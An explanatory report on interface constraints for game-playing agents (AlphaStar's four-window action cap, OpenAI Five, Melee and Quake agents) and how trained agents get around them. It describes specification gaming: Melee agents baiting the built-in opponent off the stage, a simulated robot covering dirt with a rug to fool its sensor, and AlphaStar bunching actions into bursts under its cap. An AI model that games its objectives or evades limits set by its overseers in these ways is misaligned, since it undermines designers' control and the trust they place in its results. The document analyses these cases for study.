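# Interface constraints on game-playing agents: rate caps, delays, noise and human controls, and how agents get around them

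## Game-playing agents and their mechanical advantages

An interface constraint limits what a game-playing program can observe or do, or when it can do so, without changing its goal. Researchers impose such constraints because a computer playing a video game can issue thousands of commands a minute, react almost instantly and place every click exactly, which no person can do however much they practice. An advantage that comes from speed, precision or breadth of attention rather than from better decisions is a *mechanical advantage*. Most designers would rather see their program win through another ability, usually planning or teamwork, called the *intended skill*. Common constraints cap commands per minute, add delays or random errors in aim, or restrict the program to a human's view of the screen. The results are mixed, because a program trained to win tends to exploit whatever advantage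 a constraint leaves open.

### The games

Much of the evidence comes from four commercial video games.

Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players act continuously and at the same time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units.

Dota 2 is a Valve game played between two teams of five. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the main structure in the other team's base, and a game takes about 45 minutes.

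Quake III Arena is a first-person shooter, and in its Capture the Flag mode two teams try to carry off each other's flags. In the version researchers used, the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a 2001 fighting game for the Nintendo GameCube in which characters damage each other and try to knock each other off the stage. Exchanges are fast enough to push human players to the limits of their reaction time, according to *At Human Speed* (2018).

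StarCraft players divide their skill into two parts. *Macro* is managing the economy and planning when to expand, what to build and when to attack. *Micro* is controlling individual units in combat, such as pulling a wounded soldier out of range a moment before it dies. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its StarCraft II agent, describes winning as a careful balance of the two. Speed helps with both, but much more with micro, because orders a fraction of a second apart can decide a fight. Speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM).

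### How an agent learns to play

An *agent* is a program that repeatedly receives an observation of the game and returns an action until the game ends. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent draws its next action. The policy of the paper's agent, OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019, was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable parameters.

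A *reward* is a number that the agent receives for what happens in the game. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) gave their agent one point for knocking out its opponent and took one away when the opponent knocked it out, with a small adjustment for damage dealt and taken.

*Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward. The agent plays, and the training procedure makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely next time. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, the paper on Capture the Flag, state the goal formally. The procedure looks for the policy with the highest value of

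E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over many games, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, typically just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in the sum depends on how the agent earned its points. A knockout from a reflex that no human has is worth as much as a knockout from a trap. If anything, the discount favours the reflex. Firoiu and colleagues set theirs so that a reward two seconds away counted half, and at that rate a trap that takes ten seconds to spring is worth, at the moment of laying it, one thirty-second of a point.

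In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the rest. An agent trained only by self-play faces only opponents with its own reflexes, and it may never encounter some simple human tricks. Firoiu and colleagues' Melee agent outscored all ten ranked professionals whose results they list. Then one player found that crouching at the edge of the stage kept the agent from attacking and eventually led it to fall off the other side.

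*Imitation learning* instead trains the policy to predict what a human player did next in recorded games. Hamelink (2025), for example, trained agents to predict Melee players' controller inputs from the preceding sequence of game states. Designers often begin with imitation and then use reinforcement learning. A version of AlphaStar trained only by imitation still ranked above 84% of human StarCraft II players, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

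### Fast bots that lost

For most of StarCraft's history, the strongest programs learned little or nothing. Programmers wrote most of their rules by hand and connected these "bots" to the original 1998 game, StarCraft: Brood War, through a programming interface called BWAPI. *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, by Churchill, who has helped run one of the yearly bot contests since 2011, explains that BWAPI reads the game's memory and writes commands into it. A bot connected this way doesn't have to move a mouse or scroll a screen, and it can give every unit its own orders many times a second. Bots often made crude use of this control. Churchill's own entry, which came second in 2011, waited until it had a set number of soldiers and then kept sending them at the enemy base without ever retreating.

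Overmind, a bot from the University of California, Berkeley, won the first contest in 2010 and made better use of its speed. It relied on mutalisks, flying units that can attack while moving. Human players bunch mutalisks together so that the enemy can't easily pick off a weak one, but according to the host laboratory's report, *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (EIS, 2010), not all the units in a bunch fire. Overmind kept its mutalisks constantly moving to get more damage out of them. In *APM is not everything in StarCraft*, Weber (2011) measured Overmind at 3,397 APM on average and over 10,000 in battle, while professionals commonly pass 300 at their peaks. An expert human who had competed in the 2001 World Cyber Games still beat the top bots in the contest's exhibition match.

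Weber, who had organised that contest, also had a bot, EISBot, which often beat Overmind while averaging 207 APM. His explanation was that every StarCraft strategy has a counter and that many of Overmind's orders had no effect or even reduced the damage its units did. He concluded that bots don't need an APM cap for their games against humans to be fair. One pairing of bots is weak evidence for that. Overmind's developers kept it out of the 2011 contest partly because, as Churchill records, early attacks by any of the three races beat it easily. EISBot may therefore have won because of a weakness in Overmind's opening play, in which case its wins would be little evidence of how much speed helps a bot without that weakness.

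In *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (2018), Kim, Kim and colleagues had 45 people play 270 games against 18 leading bots from the 2011 to 2015 contests. The bots usually made more than ten times as many actions per minute as a human, but people won 237 of the games. Novices lost 25 of their 90 games, intermediate players lost 7, and experts lost 1.

The players also scored each bot from 1 to 5 on several skills. Micro had the highest average score, 3.0, and most of the other skills averaged between 2.2 and 2.5. The players' main complaint was poor decision making. Bots scouted the enemy but kept to their original plan, fought on ground that favored the other side, and gave up important positions to avoid small losses. The contests did little to correct this. Newer bots beat older ones, but a bot's win rate against other bots had almost no correlation (0.05) with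 how well people thought it played.

Bots continued to lose to expert humans despite being much faster. BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* reports that in 2017 the professional Song Byung-gu beat four bots in a row in 27 minutes of total play. One of them was making 19,000 actions a minute, compared with perhaps 600 for a top human. Song attributed the bots' defeat to excessive caution. In MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*, Churchill said that state-of-the-art bots could beat some amateurs but were not even close to experts. In StarCraft II, too, computer opponents at first issued many hundreds of orders a minute and still often lost to players with better macro, according to *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014). *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that programs took about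 two decades to get from beginner to professional level, which the learning agent AlphaStar reached in December 2018.

Speed wasn't the skill anyone hoped to see, and it wasn't enough for the scripted bots to win, because their very poor judgement cancelled out their huge mechanical advantage. But an agent with decent judgement might need only a small mechanical advantage to tip a game. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks that speed can make up for poor strategy to some extent, and good strategy for a lack of speed, but that nobody knows the limits of this trade-off. Learning agents tend to have both good judgement and a mechanical advantage. The Capture the Flag agents of Jaderberg and colleagues won more often than strong human players, but they also responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people,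 and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48%. One can't tell from the score alone how much their judgement and their mechanical advantage each contributed.

### Why designers restrict the interface

Designers restrict an agent's interface to make comparisons with people fair, to steer training towards an intended skill, or to add realism. These purposes can require quite different limits.

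*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) starts from the common view that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. What counts as fair therefore depends on what the game is supposed to test. Physical strength, for example, should not affect chess, but it is the point of weightlifting. Vinyals and colleagues argue that StarCraft was designed for human reaction times and human hands, and that it becomes a different game without those limits. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's October 2019 announcement of the finished agent, accordingly gives comparability with human players as the reason for capping the agent's action rate.

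Canaan and colleagues separate *input fairness*, whether both sides get the same information in the same form, from *output fairness*, whether both have the same actions at the same speed and precision. An interface constraint can address these two but not the other differences they list, such as experience. Each AlphaStar agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft in training for its first matches. They conclude that the contest could be completely fair only if the opponent were more or less a flesh-and-blood human. Short of that, I think a designer can still remove one named advantage at a time.

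Interface limits can also steer what an agent learns, whether or not it is being compared with people. The concern here is *specification gaming*, behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its designer wanted. Firoiu and colleagues found a mild case when they trained agents against Melee's built-in opponent. Some agents learned to stand at the edge of the stage, take one hit, and let the opponent's next attack carry the opponent over the side. These knockouts counted in full, but agents trained against the built-in opponent would not have challenged even a low-level competitive player. Superhuman micro offers a similar shortcut in StarCraft. When Vinyals and colleagues loosened AlphaStar's action cap in a test, the agent got weaker. They suggest, but have not shown, that it was refining its micro at the expense of learning varied strategies.

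A designer who wants to test strategy need not copy human limits, and could hold the agent well below human speed or relax any part of the interface that has nothing to do with strategy. Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five the state of the game as lists of numbers, because they wanted to study planning and high-level decisions rather than vision, and because rendering every frame would have taken far too much computing power. The agent therefore saw everything visible to its team at every step, while a human has to click around the map for the same information. This was a sensible way to study planning, but it makes the fairness of the inputs questionable. Berner and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy but don't believe that it biased the comparison much.

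Realism can mean that the agent behaves like a person, which matters if people are going to play with it for fun. Canaan and colleagues note that very fast reactions are among the things that make an agent's play look artificial. Slowing the agent down may not be enough, though. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the bots that people rated as humanlike were overwhelmingly the ones they also credited with good decisions. Realism can also mean that the game resembles the conditions in which the technique will eventually be used. In that case a human speed limit may be wrong because, as Canaan and colleagues point out, a real-world task may require a high rate of action and access to more information than a person could process. It would make more sense to copy the delays of the machinery used for that task.

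Slowing an agent down to match human play can also prevent it from making moves that people make routinely. Melee runs at 60 frames a second, and Firoiu and colleagues let their agent act on every other frame. They would have liked to slow it further to make it more humanlike. But some characters can only make a low "short hop" if the player releases the jump button within two frames of pressing it, and a slower agent could not have done that.

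## What an interface constraint specifies and what it leaves open

An interface constraint forbids some ways of playing and permits all the rest. Let Π be the set of all policies an agent could follow, and Π_I the smaller set that the interface permits. Training looks in the smaller set for the policy that collects the most reward:

π* = argmax J(π), over all π in Π_I

J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns, and "argmax" picks the policy with the highest J. The constraint changes the set of policies that argmax can choose from, but it does not change J. For AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues placed a monitoring layer between the agent and the game. The layer let through at most 22 non-duplicate actions per five-second window, but it did not change the reward, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

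Each kind of limit rules out different policies. A rate cap rules out every policy that ever sends too many commands in one time window. A half-second delay rules out every policy that reacts to anything that happened less than half a second ago. A humanlike camera rules out policies that respond to details outside the current view. Random noise rules out perfectly reliable execution, because the input that reaches the game is partly random.

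The best policy in the smaller set can't beat the best policy in the larger one. AlphaStar still got weaker when its designers loosened its cap. This can happen because training finds a good policy rather than the best one, and a larger set may be harder to search. A limit can also have no effect, if the agent would have learned a policy that obeys it anyway.

The designer wants π* to have a property that isn't part of the definition of Π_I, such as winning by planning. Two agents that both send 200 commands a minute may win for entirely different reasons, so a cap on commands yields a planner only if the best policy it permits happens to be one. Checking why the commands worked is harder than counting them, because it requires finding out how often the agent would still have won with slower or clumsier commands.

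### Penalties, budgets and masks

Designers could instead leave the interface unchanged and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent exceeds a limit. The agent may then break the limit when doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes, so whether it keeps to the limit depends on the size of the penalty.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how hard it is to choose the size of a penalty. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. When the marker was the only requirement, every weight produced an agent that complied, and many also navigated well. With the marker and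 the lava, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that complied and still performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced such an agent.

Their remedy was *constrained reinforcement learning*. The designer names a cost, such as the share of time spent in lava, and sets a budget for it. The training procedure then works with

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

where C(π) is the average cost of the policy, d is the budget and λ is the penalty weight. While the agent is over budget, the procedure raises λ, and once the agent is under budget it lowers λ again. Nobody has to guess the weight in advance.

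This comes close to an interface constraint. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the method by how its constraints restrict the set of allowable policies. But the budget usually applies to an average. In the standard version, described in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent maximizes reward while keeping its *expected* cost within the budget. An agent with a budget of 300 actions per minute could meet it by playing half its games at 100 and half at 500. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that handle separate requests, since a bound on expected cost doesn't directly require each request to comply.

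*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a stricter budget. The expected cost from the present moment onward must stay below a threshold after every possible sequence of events, so an agent can't offset high costs in one situation with low costs in others. This still limits an expected value, while AlphaStar's monitoring layer limited the actual number of actions in every window. One can write such a cap as a budget of zero for violations, but enforcement differs in practice because a budget relies on the agent learning to comply, while the layer withholds the extra commands.

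A budget guarantees the intended result when its cost measures exactly what the designer wants to avoid. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small example. A simulated robot is supposed to carry dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells with no visible dirt. The robot can fool the sensor by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it. Osei charges a cost of 1 for each piece of dirt dealt with in either way. In every episode, then,

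gain in sensor score = dirt delivered + cost

and a hard cap of K on the cost guarantees that deliveries fall short of the gain by at most K. Osei's experiment used a fixed penalty rather than the hard cap, and mixed in demonstrations of honest cleaning. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot delivered nothing. With the penalty it stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four pieces. No such equation connects commands per minute to strategy. An agent's command rate isn't the gap between the games it won and the games it won by planning, so a cap on it puts no floor under the planning.

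*Action masking* looks even more like an interface constraint, since it works directly on what the agent may do. The policy network gives each action a score, z, and a mask, ν, equals 1 for valid actions and 0 for invalid ones. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, write the probability of action a in state s as

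π(a | s) = ν(s, a) exp(z_a) / Σ_j ν(s, j) exp(z_j)

so that an invalid action has no chance of selection. Their examples include going down a staircase where there isn't one. By their definition an invalid action either can't be carried out or leads to disaster, and some valid action is always better. A mask of this kind speeds up learning without removing any policy worth having. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) reports that masks kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents that received penalties for invalid actions sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

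An interface constraint has nearly the opposite purpose, because it removes commands that work too well. A designer can still impose one with a mask, for instance by masking everything except "wait" once the agent has used its 22 actions.

### Limits during training and limits afterwards

An agent that trains under a limit can adapt its play to it. AlphaStar trained with its cap in place, and Vinyals and colleagues describe the result as an action economy, in which the agent has to choose which commands to issue in each window.

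An agent has no chance to adapt to a limit imposed after training. Its policy was optimized for a different interface, and the limit interferes with its commands. If it has learned to send weak units forward because it can always pull them back in time, it will keep doing so when it no longer can. It may well lose to an agent that learned less but trained under the limit. A poor result under a limit added after training therefore shows how much this agent depended on its old interface, but it is weak evidence of how well an agent could play under the new one.

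Experiments on masks give some idea of the damage, although they remove a restriction after training instead of adding one. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the performance of agents trained with a mask on Craftax, a survival game, collapsed without it. The mask had always excluded invalid actions, so the agents had never needed to learn which actions were valid. When the researchers also trained the network to predict validity and used its predictions as the mask, the score was 43.2, compared with 43.9 with the true mask. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, however, agents still behaved usefully after the mask was removed. These results suggest that the harm from changing an interface depends on the task and on what the agent had to learn.

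Besides the cap it trained with, AlphaStar had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between observing a frame and acting on it, caused by computation and the network connection. According to Vinyals and colleagues, this delay was present in its real-time games but not in training, so the agent could not learn to allow for it.

Designers who don't know the final limit in advance can vary it during training and tell the agent the current value. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* describes a similar 2019 method, in which the agent's estimate of future reward depends on its remaining budget. One agent can then learn to play under a range of budgets.

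### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a limit can weaken an agent and still fail to achieve its purpose. Suppose that training has ten units of effort to divide among speed, precision and strategy. Each unit adds 5 to the agent's playing strength if spent on speed, 3 if spent on precision, and 2 if spent on strategy. Training puts the effort wherever it adds the most strength.

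| Limits | Speed | Precision | Strategy | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Speed at most 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 34 |
| Precision at most 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Speed and precision at most 2 each | 2 | 2 | 6 | 28 |

The speed cap reduces the agent's strength by about a third, and all eight freed units go to precision. A designer who saw only the results might wrongly conclude that the unfair advantage was gone and that the remaining wins came from strategy.

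Tightening the speed cap doesn't help either. If the designer bans speed outright, the agent puts all ten units into precision and reaches a strength of 30. Strategy gets its six units only when the designer caps both speed and precision. Even then, if the agent could also exploit a view of the whole map for 2.5 strength per unit, it would move all six units there. Strategy gets some effort only if the caps on all the channels that add more strength per unit than strategy total less than ten units.

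These results depend on two assumptions. One is that the tenth unit of effort in a channel adds as much strength as the first. If returns diminish, the agent spreads its effort. Suppose effort on speed, precision and strategy adds 5, 3 and 2 times its square root to the agent's strength. With no limits, the agent puts about 6.6 units into speed, 2.4 into precision and 1.1 into strategy. A speed cap of 2 raises the effort on strategy to about 2.5 without a second cap, though more than two-thirds of the freed effort still goes to precision.

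The other assumption is that the channels don't affect each other. In real games they often do, since a plan to attack in three places at once is little use to an agent that can't give the orders in time. If returns are fixed again, but with a bonus equal to the units of speed multiplied by the units of strategy, an agent with no limits puts 6.5 units of effort into speed and 3.5 into strategy. With speed capped at 2 units, each unit of strategy returns 2 plus a bonus of 2. This is more than precision returns, so the agent puts its other eight units into strategy. With a cap of half a unit, strategy returns only 2.5 per unit, and the agent switches to precision. So when speed and strategy support each other, tightening a speed cap can first more than double the effort spent on strategy and then eliminate it.

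Speed and strategy may not be separate channels in StarCraft. In the discussion under Korzekwa's essay on AlphaStar, a former semi-professional player argued that people can click much faster than they do in real games, but are held back by the time it takes to work out the right move. On this account, professionals differ from amateurs in how quickly they can do that. A cap on clicks would then limit the output of a skill that is partly strategic. Another contributor observed that bringing speed alone anywhere near human levels takes at least two or three parameters. If so, "speed" in the table covers several channels, and a cap on one of them leaves the others unrestricted.

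### Fair limits and limits that favor strategy

A participant in the same discussion distinguished two views of what limits are for, which this report calls the fairness view and the rich-strategy view. On the fairness view, the agent's speed, reactions, camera and accuracy should all match a human player's. On the rich-strategy view, limits should push the agent into play that is interesting to watch and analyze, and they needn't resemble human limits.

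Someone who takes the fairness view starts by measuring human players. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent for the fighting game Blade & Soul whose decisions took effect after an average of 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time of the game's professionals. The agent and its opponents also used the same character class and skills. Against professionals, an aggressive version won 11 of 12 games, a balanced version won 5 of 12, and a defensive version won 5 of 10. The samples are small, but equal reaction times evidently allowed both even and one-sided contests.

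Measurements alone don't show which differences between agents and human players matter. Canaan and colleagues borrow a criterion from robot soccer, "preserving the essence of the game". Under this criterion, a robot shouldn't run much faster than a person and should communicate with its teammates only by sounds that a human could hear. If the robots won under those limits, most people would agree that they had won at soccer. By the same criterion, AlphaGo didn't need a robotic arm to place its stones, because handling stones isn't part of being good at Go. StarCraft is harder to judge because fast hands have always been part of being good at it. Vinyals and colleagues concede that no notion of fairness in real-time matches is universally accepted, and they set AlphaStar's limits in consultation with professional players and Blizzard employees.

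Someone with the rich-strategy view asks instead which advantages crowd out strategy. In the worked example, a channel that yielded only 1 per unit could go without a cap, although someone concerned with fairness would want one. Korzekwa's suggested reference point of 215 actions per minute would suit the rich-strategy view. It was the lowest peak combat speed for a winning player in the professional games he analyzed. People can evidently win at the highest level at that speed, so it isn't an unreasonable limit for an agent, though he may have missed a higher peak in the same game.

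The participant who distinguished the two views would have used a single limit, a delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds. Very fast and accurate clicks are much less useful if the battle has changed by the time they land. A delay therefore makes both speed and precision less useful, whereas a cap limits how much the agent can use one channel. With a delay, the designer wouldn't have to calibrate many separate limits, provided that the agent can't predict the next half second well enough to compensate.

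Designers sometimes adopt limits that fit one of these views for reasons that belong to the other. In November 2025, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Musk proposed a match between xAI's Grok 5 and the best human team at League of Legends, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. The model would watch the monitor through a camera, and it would react and click no faster than a person. These are fairness limits, but International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* says they are meant to make the model rely on strategic understanding. The match still had no date in April 2026. The reported rules limit how fast the model may click but not how accurately, and accuracy is where all the freed effort went in the worked example.

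Some people reject the rich-strategy view altogether. Canaan and colleagues cite an argument by Haomiao Huang that AlphaStar is meant to yield techniques for real-world problems, so it is good if the agent finds a strategy that makes the most of its advantages. Contributors to the discussion of Korzekwa's essay added that human players also look for unintended advantages, and discovered much of the game's strategy that way. One of them pointed to the stalker, a unit that can teleport short distances. A large army of stalkers is supposed to lose to a large army of immortals, a heavier unit, but it can win with superhuman control. An agent with that much control has less reason to scout the enemy's army or build the right counter. If many of StarCraft's matchups work this way, part of its strategy exists only because human players are slow, and a faster agent has no reason to learn it.

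## Action-rate caps and bursts of activity

An agent with a cap on its average action rate can act slowly for most of a game and very fast for a few seconds. AlphaStar did this in its first games against professionals, and the debate over those games produced much of the public evidence on how rate caps work in practice.

DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 a week later. TLO specialized in the Zerg, one of the game's three races, but played these games as the Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019, in which MaNa beat a newer version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map.

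DeepMind reported average speeds of 277 actions per minute (APM) for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that the agent had won through better decisions rather than a higher click rate. But Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher, recounts in an essay on the matches that viewers had seen AlphaStar reach 900 and sometimes 1,500 APM. The most disputed game was the fourth against MaNa, in which AlphaStar's stalkers wore down an army of immortals, the unit that is supposed to beat them. Irpan thinks people were angry because DeepMind had broken an implied promise that AlphaStar would act within human limits. In his view, nobody would have minded an agent that openly used thousands of APM throughout.

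DeepMind's evidence for its conclusion was weak. It compared an agent that used a camera with one that saw the whole map and found them almost equally strong, but this tested the effect of what the agent could see, not how fast it could act. Average action rates are also weak evidence, since a player with a low average can still be faster in every fight. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a clarification to its chart, explaining that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire hotkeys and his key setup, and that AlphaStar's effective bursts were sometimes faster than those of both players.

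### The four limits

AlphaStar did have a cap in these games. It consisted of four limits, each covering a different length of time:

| Window | Limit as a rate | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

Whenever the agent sent an action that would break one of the limits, the interface dropped it. If N(w) is the number of actions that have gone through in the last w seconds, a new action goes through only if

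N(5) < 50, N(15) < 100, N(30) < 160 and N(60) < 300

DeepMind took the values from statistics on human play, after consulting TLO and Blizzard. People speed up for short spells, so the permitted rate is higher in the shorter windows. The limits apply at the same time, so an agent that uses 50 actions in five seconds has 50 left for the next ten seconds and can keep up 600 APM for ten seconds at most.

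None of the limits controls how the agent spreads its actions within the shortest window. The game advances 22.4 steps a second, according to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind paper on learning StarCraft II from recorded games. An agent that acted on every step could use up its 50 actions in 2.2 seconds, a rate of 1,344 APM, and then do nothing for the rest of the window.

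The size of a possible burst also depends on whether the windows slide. In the formula above, each window always ends at the present moment. If a cruder counter reset every five seconds instead, an agent could send 50 actions just before a reset and 50 just after it, or 100 actions in about four and a half seconds.

### Why it pays to save actions

Suppose that a minute of play contains one fight lasting ten seconds. An action is worth 10 points during the fight and 1 point at any other time. Under an even cap of 5 actions a second, the agent gets 50 actions in the fight and 250 outside it:

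50 × 10 + 250 × 1 = 750

The four limits allow the same 300 actions in the minute, but as many as 100 of them can fall in the fight:

100 × 10 + 200 × 1 = 1,200

To manage this, the agent has to send nothing for five seconds before the fight and five seconds after it, because the 15-second limit is also 100. The other 200 actions fit into the remaining 40 seconds if the agent spaces them suitably. Saving actions for the fight is the best policy here, almost regardless of the exact numbers. If an action is worth v points in the fight and one point elsewhere, an agent that saves actions scores 50(v − 1) points more than one that spreads them evenly, which is a gain whenever v is greater than 1.

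Saving actions helps most in short fights. In a two-second fight, an agent with a full budget can take 44 actions, compared with 10 under the even cap. In a thirty-second fight, it can take 160, compared with 150. The example also assumes that the hundredth action in a fight is worth as much as the first. That can't be quite true, but an agent that can direct every unit separately has many useful actions to take in a large battle.

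AlphaStar could learn to save actions because, with each action, it also chose how many game steps to wait before looking at the game again and acting. It first learned these waits from human games, and reinforcement learning could then lengthen or shorten them. If the agent won more often after waiting through quiet spells, training would make those waits more common, without the agent needing an explicit notion of a budget.

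Even a hand-built agent has to prioritize its actions under a rate cap. *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent whose modules each propose commands. PySC2, DeepMind's toolkit for StarCraft II, limited the agent's actions per minute, so when there were too many proposals, a scheduler carried out the oldest ones. This was good enough because the agent used few actions, but its designers expected to need a more sophisticated or even a learned scheduler once it took up complex micro. A scheduler trained to win would presumably learn to prioritize commands for fights.

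### What the replays show

Korzekwa used the replay files, which record every command, to compare AlphaStar's bursts with human ones. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average than MaNa (180 APM against 270) and a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). Taken alone, these figures support DeepMind.

MaNa reached his peak action rate early in the game, when he used hotkeys to flick between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, possibly to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the fight that probably decided the game. It was moving separate groups of units into MaNa's base, concentrating fire on the most vulnerable enemies and lifting others off the ground with a special ability, while giving a few orders in its own base.

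Korzekwa therefore needed to know how fast people can act in combat. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit which professionals were exceptionally fast, and found 51 tournament replays that included them. He used 15 of these, leaving out files that no longer opened and games too similar to others, and stopping once he had enough. For each player he recorded the three highest five-second peaks, noted whether the player was mainly fighting at the time, and added two to four more five-second stretches of combat.

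Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, with a few much higher. The highest peaks always included actions other than fighting, such as repeated clicks or orders to train units. Leaving those actions out, Korzekwa couldn't say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in a fight.

In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 actions per minute (APM) for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions. It averaged over 500 APM for more than five seconds on six occasions. In each of its five wins, its combat speed peaked at just under 500 APM or higher. Korzekwa found no redundant or imprecise clicks in these bursts. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that it probably won through speed.

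He lists several possible sources of error:

- He relied on a small number of Reddit users and friends to choose the players.
- He judged by eye whether a player was mostly fighting, and he isn't an expert on the game.
- The software he used seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when the bins are only five seconds long.
- The choice of five seconds was somewhat arbitrary.
- The software left out camera movements and perhaps other actions he didn't know about.

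Some of these errors work against his conclusion, so correcting them would strengthen it. He sought out the fastest humans, so his sample should overstate how fast professionals usually are. Five-second bins also hide shorter bursts, which an agent can perform better than a person. The misplaced events and the judgements by eye are more worrying because either could shift an individual peak a long way, but they would have to favor AlphaStar repeatedly to produce 14 such bursts.

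MaNa also attributed his defeats mainly to AlphaStar's mechanics. He said the agent came out ahead in their games whenever the two armies were of similar size.

The agent's decisions still matter. Irpan points out that micro involves many quick decisions about when to engage and when to retreat, and he was impressed by how well AlphaStar made them. The former semi-professional who commented under Korzekwa's essay called the whole debate about fairness somewhat misguided. He said he would also beat a complete beginner without much long-term planning, so a designer who wants to test planning should choose a game that can't be won without it. He suggested Frozen Synapse, in which players plan their moves in turns. That is reasonable advice for someone who hasn't yet chosen a game, but it doesn't help interpret AlphaStar's wins, which DeepMind had explicitly attributed to something other than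 click rate.

### What counts as an action

These disputes were hard to settle partly because people counted actions per minute (APM) in different ways. StarCraft II's own counter counts a command with a target, such as an attack on a particular unit, as two actions. It counts a command without a target as one, selecting units as one, and moving the camera as zero. DeepMind's four limits counted each of the agent's actions once. Fifty targeted attack orders in five seconds are therefore 600 APM by DeepMind's count and 1,200 by the game's.

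This explains how viewers could see 900 APM while the cap was working as intended, but not how they could see 1,500. Mathieu and colleagues write that one action in the agent's interface combines up to three ordinary ones: selecting units, choosing an ability and choosing a target. If the game also gave a point for the selection, the December cap would allow a reading of up to 1,800. A human would have had to select the units separately, so one AlphaStar action could do more than one human action even when both were counted the same way.

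The minutes also differ in length. At the usual speed setting, the game's clock runs about 1.38 times as fast as a real one, according to *APM Types*, the help page of the replay-analysis program Sc2gears. A player who makes 300 actions in a real minute therefore makes about 217 per minute of game time. Programs also differ in which actions they count. BWChart, a tool for the original StarCraft, counted hotkey selections but not minimap clicks, according to Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*.

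Human action counts include many actions that do nothing or take little effort. Korzekwa examined a ten-second stretch in which the champion Serral made 100 actions. About a third came from holding down or repeatedly pressing a key to turn one kind of unit into another. With the right settings, a keyboard can repeat a key more than 100 times a second, or 6,000 times a minute. Players also click repeatedly on the same spot, which is called spam clicking. When Korzekwa tried it in a game against the built-in computer opponent, he averaged 130 actions per minute, up from 50 in an earlier game. He thought he had played about equally well in both.

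Effective actions per minute (EPM) are supposed to solve this problem by leaving out the redundant commands. *DSGBench* (2025), a set of strategic games for testing language-model agents, reports both measures for StarCraft II:

APM = N_actions / T  EPM = N_effective / T

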